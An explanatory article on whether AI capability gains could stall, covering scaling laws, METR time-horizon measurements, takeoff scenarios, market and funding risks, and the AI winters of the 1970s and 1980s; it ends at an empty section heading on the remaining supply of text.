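# Can AI progress stall? The evidence for a slowdown in capability gains and what it would change

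## What a stall in AI progress would be, and why it could be a risk

A stall in artificial intelligence (AI) would be a period of years in which the best AI systems gain little new capability, whatever the cause. People who take the possibility seriously point to known weaknesses of current systems: engineers struggle to trace their faults, training them takes enormous amounts of data, and they often do worse in ordinary work than in tests. Developers have so far made up for much of this by spending more, and a stall could follow if that stopped working. The opposite fear is that AI systems will soon do the research that produces their successors, and capability will then rise faster than anyone can manage.

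As of December 2026, measured AI progress on well-specified tasks is fast, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. People disagree about how much this progress carries over to work that can't be checked automatically, and about how long it will last.

### How developers make and test a model

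A current AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets these automatically. In the first stage, pretraining, the program feeds the network text, and often images or other data, and has it predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning because they all help with prediction.

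In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Where software can check the answers, the model can practise at enormous scale without people grading the results. This is why the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to show, such as when choosing a new research direction.

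Both stages consume compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A network with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the finished model costs roughly 2 × N operations for every token it reads or writes, here 200 billion. A developer can choose to spend more at this point, by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the same parameters then often give better answers. So a limit on the size of training runs would not by itself stop capability from rising.

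A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare models. To calculate its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks and then has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

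### Stall, slowdown, winter, crash, pause and takeoff

Discussions of an AI "wall" or "bubble" tend to run several different events together. Any of them can happen without the others.

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, describes one way progress could stall. Researchers might conclude that the design behind today's language models cannot handle tasks that require more independent action, and switch to another approach. Breakthroughs and new products would become rare during the switch, even if the laboratories stayed busy and well funded.

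A slowdown is milder than a stall. It is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gains that does not reach zero. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. A return to threefold growth would be a slowdown, but if models could do one-hour tasks when it began, they could still do nine-hour tasks two years later.

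An AI winter is a collapse of funding, commercial demand and reputation for AI research. The field went through one in the 1970s and another starting in the late 1980s. Research can still advance during one. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a computational neuroscientist, points out that convolutional neural networks, which later transformed image recognition, date from the 1980s. A small number of researchers kept developing them through the second winter.

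A market crash is a steep fall in the share prices of AI companies and their suppliers. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq index fell 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). METR published its finding of rapid improvement on the last day of that slide. The analysts in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) blamed debt, doubtful profits, the US midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and did not mention any halt in capability. Investors were also still funding AI, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $91 billion in its stock market debut the day before the slide ended.

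In a deliberate pause, developers or governments choose to halt training or release. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. A pause like this might leave a gap in a chart of new releases, but the gap would not be evidence about the technology's limits.

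Takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, usually because AI systems do the research. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes versions of takeoff by what happens once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. In the fast version, AI systems that improve AI systems become vastly superhuman within months. In the slow version, this takes years because the loop also requires automating the machines and plants that AI depends on. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and Cotra allows for a case in which AI does most of the research but only keeps progress at its old pace, because research would have stagnated without it.

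No takeoff has yet occurred, but METR has measured a speedup that might resemble the start of one. Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A one-time increase to a faster but steady rate would look the same at this stage.

Use of AI can lag while its capability rises. A Stanford panel that assesses the field every five years concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way", since its effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or company returns (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Weak returns are therefore poor evidence of a stall, although they can help cause one if investors lose patience.

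### The argument for a stall

Sceptics put the case in different ways, but most versions draw on four premises.

1. Faults in learned systems are hard to find and fix.
2. Models need far more data than people do to learn comparable things.
3. Success in tests does not reliably carry over to work.
4. More spending cannot cover these gaps indefinitely.

From these it is supposed to follow that, at some point, the best systems will go for years with little gain.

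The premise about faults rests on how training works. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace an error to specific lines of code and change them. A trained network's behaviour is spread over billions of parameters, so the usual remedy is more training, which may disrupt something that worked before. The relevant evidence is mostly engineering records, such as studies of bugs, accounts of failed training runs and reports on how long repairs took. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI, work from AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) can look finished but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes make supervision more work, but they do not show that developers are unable to repair the models.

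Evidence on whether data limits progress comes from training experiments that vary the amount of data and from estimates of how much good text is left. The neuroscientist's forum post argues that better hardware and algorithms would only deliver the current models sooner, because data sets the ceiling. Commenters replied that people learn from far fewer examples, which proves that methods needing less data exist. The neuroscientist answered that evolution may have done part of the brain's training in advance. If so, human learning is weaker proof that an artificial network could learn from so little data when starting from scratch. The commenters did not refute the premise that data limits current models, but whether progress would therefore stall remains open, because the large gap between people and models also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Forecasts of a data shortage have a mixed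 record. In 2023, Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, relayed a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. The Stanford panel now describes a shortage of new, high-quality data, yet measured gains have continued.

Checking the claim about tests and work requires both benchmark scores and logs of what the same models achieve in real jobs. One reason to expect a gap between them is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can check, and benchmark designers favour the same kind of task. Scores are therefore likely to rise fastest where training is easiest. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) extrapolates time horizons from benchmark scores and compares them with records of research tasks inside two companies.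 At an 80% success rate, he finds the extrapolated horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His comparison depends on converting one kind of score into another, which adds error. Evidence from users is looser. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi judges that OpenAI's latest model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted, and reports that most of the feedback on it has been negative.

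AI's performance on real work can trail its test scores by a wide margin and still improve quickly, so the gap alone is not a stall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The argument therefore depends most on the premise about spending. Company accounts, supplies of chips and electricity, and economic models of research are all relevant to it. *METR Time Horizons* gives one concrete mechanism. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can multiply that spending by ten and raise the total bill by only 9%. Once it takes half of the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. Further gains from reinforcement learning then require money that is also needed for everything else. The Stanford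 panel already considers compute for frontier models too expensive, and expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish when gains would fade or at what level. The neuroscientist argues that a single binding constraint is enough to end exponential growth, and expects AI to top out at about the level of a very intelligent person with access to all human knowledge. One commenter agreed that growth must eventually flatten, but expected this to happen far above human level. Hardly anyone denies that growth has a limit. The level of that limit matters more, because one far above human ability would not prevent a takeoff. To support a stall in the coming years, the argument needs evidence that the weaknesses will persist despite the new methods developers try, and that funding for these attempts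 will run short before one succeeds.

### Why a stall could do harm, and why some would welcome it

The most obvious harm from a stall is that some benefits of AI would arrive late or not at all. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recently presented CellGemma, a model that predicts how human cells respond to possible treatments and could speed up drug development. Such tools would remain available in a stall, but better ones would take longer to arrive. The loss would be larger if Cotra's sceptical case is right and science needs AI just to avoid stagnating.

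Financial damage could be more sudden. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI who thinks a stall unlikely, that hitting a wall could bring a real crash. Borrowing has increased the possible losses. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), from the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that AI-related debt issues passed $500 billion in 2026. The largest cloud and data-centre operators issued $279 billion of this, more than two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. The European Central Bank has warned that firms in the AI supply chain own parts of one another and depend on mutual commitments, which makes the debt harder to judge. One firm's losses could then spread to its partners. Share prices fell in the autumn of 2026 without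 a stall, but a stall would also remove the expectation of future growth on which lenders and shareholders still rely.

Leicht argues that policymakers would read a plateau as proof that earlier warnings about AI were false, and would then distrust both the people who gave those warnings and what they proposed. Industry might also push harder to remove safeguards to restart progress. He expects a plateau to be temporary, and the years after it could be the dangerous ones. By then, computing power would be cheaper and companies would have built AI into their products, so a new method could spread within months, leaving little time to find its flaws. This part of his argument assumes that hardware keeps improving during the stall. If a shortage of chips or capital caused the stall, the next method would have less computing power to draw on.

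Some safety research may also not transfer to the AI systems developed after a stall. Work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and on training models with human feedback is often specific to the present kind of system. If progress resumes with a different kind, researchers may have to start some of that work again just as capabilities begin to improve quickly. Leicht described this scenario in 2024 but did not measure how much of the work would transfer. Any change of method would carry the same risk, with or without a stall before it.

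Others would welcome a stall. The neuroscientist's post treats slower progress as time to change laws, regulate the use of AI and adjust expectations. Cotra similarly argues for slowing down if takeoff would otherwise be fast, since a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives would be well worth having. Shareholders might gain too. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of it went on serving paid use. Világgazdaság reasons that slower development could let the company earn more from the models it already has.

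The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. Along with its delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment, and it has a date for resuming. A stall would come with no such plan or date. If Leicht is right about the politics, a stall would also weaken the demand for preparation while it lasted.

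## The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s

AI research has twice lost funding and standing after its leaders promised more than their methods could deliver. Popular histories date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993, although historians dispute both the dates and whether the first one happened at all. The earlier disappointment was with machine translation, simple neural networks and programs meant to solve any kind of problem, and the later one was with expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The technical obstacles were real in both periods, but funders often had other reasons for cutting budgets.

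### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. From the mid-1950s, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency funded research on translating Russian documents into English. The field had looked promising in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating a small set of selected sentences. Ten years later the agencies wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

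The preface to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two grounds for funding machine translation research: it could be scientifically interesting, or it could promise to save money or meet a practical need. The committee judged machine translation on the practical ground, and human translators were a cheap alternative. Washington's employment service had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

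Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reviews the committee's evidence that machine translations needed a lot of correction. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to edit its output, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. Unedited output took about twice as long to read as a good human translation. Once a document had more than 20 readers, the extra reading time made machine translation more expensive than human translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

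The committee's chairman, John Pierce, also warned that experiments with miniature models of language were "seriously deceptive", because the real problems appear only with a large grammar, dictionary and body of text. The committee printed the 1954 sentences beside recent output from four systems, and the 1954 sentences read better. Hutchins considers this comparison unfair, since the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems took whatever text they were given. It is still an early example of a good test result that did not carry over to ordinary work.

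ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins finds that this figure included conferences, research abroad and probably much computer equipment, and estimates that $12–13 million went to translation research in the United States. After the report, substantial federal funding stopped for about two decades. Pierce proposed $2.5–3 million a year to protect the more basic study of language with computers. But some of the decline came before the report. Georgetown received no money after 1963, and three other universities had ended their projects by 1964. The University of Texas continued until 1975. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins dates the field's revival, with new approaches, to the 1980s.

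### What a perceptron cannot compute

Neural networks faced a mathematical objection. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed with US Navy money, multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such devices. The best-known limit, which Senator (2026) also cites in *Implications for AI Research*, is that a perceptron of this kind cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

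Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The inputs (0, 0) must produce 0, so t cannot be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each produce 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. Adding these gives

w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t

The inputs (1, 1) therefore also produce 1, when the answer should be 0. No choice of weights avoids this.

The proof applies only to networks with a single layer of weights. A network with another layer in the middle can compute XOR, but researchers at the time had no good general method for training one. Most of them abandoned neural networks, and for more than a decade the leading laboratories worked on programs that manipulate symbols by rules of logic.

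### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Those programs came under attack in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science there, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months on it. The resulting *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains his survey and replies from researchers.

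Lighthill saw value in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He doubted the work that was supposed to join them into one science, such as building robots that could see, handle objects and solve everyday problems in a world of toy blocks. He singled out one of the causes of failure, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as a problem gets larger.

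Suppose a program is looking for a proof and can take three possible steps at each point. There are 3 sequences of one step, 9 of two, 27 of three, 59,049 of ten and about 3.5 billion of twenty. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only about six steps deeper in the same time, because six more steps multiply the work by 729. Extra knowledge can also make the search harder. If more facts give the program six options at each point instead of three, the number of ten-step sequences rises from 59,049 to about 60 million.

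Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when people had built in detailed knowledge of the particular problem. His example was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He regarded this dependence as a serious setback for the larger claims about machine intelligence. He also pointed to an automatic aircraft landing system that used conventional engineering and had a certified failure rate below one in ten million.

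John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and had developed heuristics, rules of thumb for narrowing a search, to deal with it. In the example above, a heuristic that safely discards one of the three options at each point cuts the number of twenty-step sequences from 3.5 billion to about 1 million. The number still grows exponentially, so the heuristic postpones the problem without removing it. McCarthy also replied that an aircraft needs no AI to land by radio on a clear runway, but would need it to find a dirt strip and land among cows and potholes. He conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that some inventors of general methods had published predictions that failed.

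According to the overview that accompanies Lighthill and colleagues' report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but no new large programme began until after a review meeting in 1982. The technical argument may not have been the reason for the decision, though. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

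American funding changed for political reasons too. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders combined, and most of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford. It had supported well-connected groups without requiring them to compete formally or commit to specific results. Haigh reports that in 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The agency became DARPA, with a D for Defense, and attached more conditions to its grants. These changes would have made it harder for AI laboratories to get funding even if their programs had been doing well.

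### Did the first winter happen?

Haigh thinks AI grew steadily throughout the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Google's count of phrases in English-language books also shows mentions of artificial intelligence rising throughout the decade.

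These figures make it hard to argue that people abandoned the field, but they do not show what happened to its funding. Someone could join an interest group without having a grant, and a phrase can become more common in books because critics use it. Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may well have suffered. He suggests that their researchers and graduates shaped how the period is remembered, since they were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. A general winter across all countries and all of AI is not well documented, although the British loss of confidence and the collapse of funding for machine translation are.

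### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Lighthill had criticised AI programs for depending on detailed knowledge, and the next boom grew out of that dependence. Edward Feigenbaum, who had worked on Dendral at Stanford, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes how this method became an industry.

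Its showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned a customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build. The first release had 480 rules. Each consisted of a condition and an action, and a separate program called an inference engine applied them in a loop:

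1. The engine compares the conditions of the rules with the known facts about the order.
2. It picks a rule whose condition is met and carries out the action.
3. It records the result as a new fact and starts again, until no rule applies.

In a simplified case, an order includes a disk drive, so a rule adds the controller that runs it. The controller needs a slot, so another rule checks for a free one. If the cabinet is full, another rule adds a second cabinet, which may require a larger power supply.

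Engineers could read every rule, unlike the parameters of a neural network, but a large rule base was hard to maintain because changing one rule could affect what others did. Doubling a set from 480 rules to 960 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 114,960 to 460,320. Most pairs never interact, but whoever edits a rule has to know which ones do. New products also made old rules wrong, and the program could not learn the changes by itself.

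The brittleness of expert systems added to the work. Senator uses the word to mean that they became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They lacked common sense and handled incomplete or uncertain information poorly. Engineers could add rules for exceptions, but each new rule created combinations that nobody had tested.

DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at an assumed $150,000 each, they would have cost less than $9 million a year, so if DEC's figure was roughly right, the savings were more than four times the staff cost. Few companies had a problem so large and repetitive, however. Many bought software to replace experts, then found that they had to hire specialists to maintain it, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

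Governments also funded AI research. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to develop computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as a threat to American industry, and in 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving military vehicles as one of its test cases. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. Commercial investment was large for the time, and Senator gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion for 1985.

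### The warning of 1984

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held at the height of the boom on how the boom might end. Drew McDermott of Yale, who is not the McDermott who designed XCON, opened with a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He said some people already called this an "AI Winter", but he did not think it likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

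Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how this could happen. Large companies such as Xerox and Exxon were setting up AI groups, often staffed by people who had learned the subject from a book. He expected the groups to produce less than their companies hoped, and the companies' presidents to then complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the officials who ran AI research. Minsky was not on the panel, although popular accounts, including *This week in The History of AI*, attribute the 1984 warning to him and Schank. The transcript mentions Minsky only as a guest at an unrelated seminar.

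The other speakers were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. When asked about the agency's cuts to speech research in the 1970s, he said most of its AI programme had survived them and put the chance of a repeat at "nil". XCON's designer argued that disappointed customers would become better informed, not turn against AI. An audience member asked him for successful systems other than his own, and he named several but did not know how much money they saved.

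B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made the more technical criticism that people who saw a working system assumed they needed only more of the same, whether 30,000 rules or a faster machine. Strategic Computing rested on a similar assumption, that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware.

### How the boom ended

Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed largely because Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers at far lower prices, and the makers of Lisp machines could not keep up. Expert systems could run on the cheaper computers too, so the collapse was not evidence that AI itself had stopped improving.

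Many software companies sold "shells", inference engines without any rules, but most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting the knowledge to put in it. Buyers wanted finished products for their own industries. Senator adds that even a good system often handled only a small part of someone's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's working time, so automating it saved less than the developers had hoped.

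DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Its speech recognition research had gone well, but other parts of Strategic Computing had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. The agency's leaders moved computing research towards high-performance numerical calculation. Haigh concludes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the worst case was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it, but this overstates what happened to the start-ups. By Senator's account, the Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, and Teknowledge survived until at least 2007. AI's reputation suffered more. By 2010, references to AI in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency, and no AI researcher won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and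 2010.

### What went on during the winter

Some of the most important work of the period was on neural networks. In the 1980s researchers took up backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, so that a program can adjust them all. The perceptron had lacked such a method, and developers still use backpropagation to train today's models. Many AI specialists paid little attention. In two sentences of her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich had dismissed networks that learn from a random start, because none had met "with any degree of success". Researchers who continued to work on neural networks often used other names for their field, such as machine learning or pattern recognition.

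AI more broadly turned towards probability and large collections of data, as Haigh recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM. Software companies built rule-based processing into ordinary database products. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess, whose search tree is a classic case of the combinatorial explosion. The winter also varied by country, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

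AI lost funding and reputation in the second winter, but capability gains stalled only in some areas. Expert systems stalled, while chess programs and speech recognition continued to improve.

### How far the comparison holds today

Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and people remember them because they ended badly. Haigh notes that overconfident predictions from the same era about computer graphics and databases eventually came true and were surpassed. Relational databases began much as expert systems did, with a bold and disputed idea, university prototypes and a wave of start-ups, but they became standard business software.

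The second winter shows how long a gap between methods can last. Researchers had backpropagation in the 1980s, but neural networks did not take over the field until the 2010s, when developers had far more data and much faster chips. More funding around 1990 might have sped this up a little, but it could hardly have bought data that did not yet exist. A future stall could last just as long if the next method also depended on something money could not quickly buy.

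Today's AI has much broader support. Senator compares the $1 billion of 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024, without adjusting for inflation, and cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. Most of the money now comes from private investors and companies. Developers also have large revenues and many users, so one critical report to a government could not have the effect that ALPAC's did. A developer can also improve one model for all its customers, whereas each buyer of an expert system had to maintain its own rules.

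In Communications of the ACM, Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to funding cuts: it had few products anyone would pay for, it was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, and it needed very expensive computers. Only the first has clearly changed. A few companies still train the most capable models, on hardware that costs far more than any machine of the 1970s, and they rely on shareholders and lenders to help pay for it. Investors can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to the technology, as Congress did in 1973, and AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 while measured capability was still rising.

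## What training experiments show about scale and data

Developers of language models have bet on scaling up existing methods, as did the enthusiasts B. Chandrasekaran criticised in 1984, but they have better evidence. They train many small models, measure how the error falls as the models and their data grow, and extend the curve to predict the error of larger models they have not yet trained. These predictions have held up well so far, but each improvement costs more than the last, and continuing along the curve requires fresh text, which may soon run short.

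### How researchers fit a scaling law

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in a sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as compute, data and parameter count increase. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the pattern became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore use cheap training runs to predict how an expensive one will turn out.

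Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between size and data. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The team described the results with one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. To fit the formula, a program starts from many guesses for the five constants E, A, B, a and b, and adjusts them until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones.

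Kaplan's team had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model that had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven percentage points higher on a test of knowledge across many subjects.

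The advice was sound, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, while the published ones implied about 70, which contradicted the original team's other two methods and the way they had trained Chinchilla.

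| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice on balancing model size and data. Forecasts of the remaining loss are less certain because they depend on the exact values of the scaling law's constants.

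### What ten times the compute buys

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss works out as follows:

- Limited parameters: 482.01 / (70 billion)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815
- Limited data: 2085.43 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752
- Reducible loss: 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 0.1567

Adding E gives a total loss of about 1.974. Suppose a developer has ten times the compute. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the developer can multiply both the parameters and the tokens by about 3.16, the square root of ten. The new model has 221 billion parameters and reads 4.4 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss is about 0.104, a third lower than before. The total loss falls by less than 3%, to 1.921, because most of it is irreducible.

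Each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss falls by 0.053 the first time, 0.035 the second and 0.023 the third. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) shows how to reduce the formula to one in compute alone, where the reducible loss is proportional to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With the corrected constants, the exponent is about −0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes about 2,400 times the original amount.

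Steady percentage gains therefore require compute to grow exponentially. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about fourfold a year in spending on pretraining compute. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If a developer instead added a fixed amount each year, equal to its present compute, the first tenfold increase would take nine years and the next ninety. Pretraining gains would then slow sharply, even if the method worked as well as before.

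Lu argues that developers can avoid this only if they keep doubling efficiency, the amount of useful calculation they get from each unit of electricity, through better chips, arithmetic and software. Past gains have been large. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on one standard test fell more than 280-fold. That figure is for running models, though, and training costs may not fall as fast. The supply of chips and power could also limit growth in compute.

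### From loss to capability

No one can tell from a smooth fall in loss when a model will be able to do a particular task. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which even a weak model predicts well. A skill that affects only a few tokens, such as spotting the error in a proof, can improve a lot while the average hardly changes.

Capability can also rise suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36%, and at 99% it succeeds 82%. A test that scores only the final answer would show a jump from 36% to 82%, although accuracy per step rose by only four percentage points.

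On average, lower loss goes with better performance. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites research that relates pretraining loss to task scores, and developers would have little reason to scale up otherwise. But that relation has to be measured separately. Lu similarly argues that the scaling law describes how loss changes with compute and doesn't guarantee a given level of ability at any amount of compute.

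People who accept the curve can therefore still disagree about what more scale would achieve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence, expects that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that a hundredfold increase would remove 56% of the remaining reducible loss, but it does not predict whether that would transform what a model can do.

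Developers have also moved away from the goal that Hoffmann's team set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run, and some are now trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Such large training sets bring developers closer to the limits of the text supply. The curve also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so gains from pretraining could flatten without overall progress stalling.

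### How much text is left

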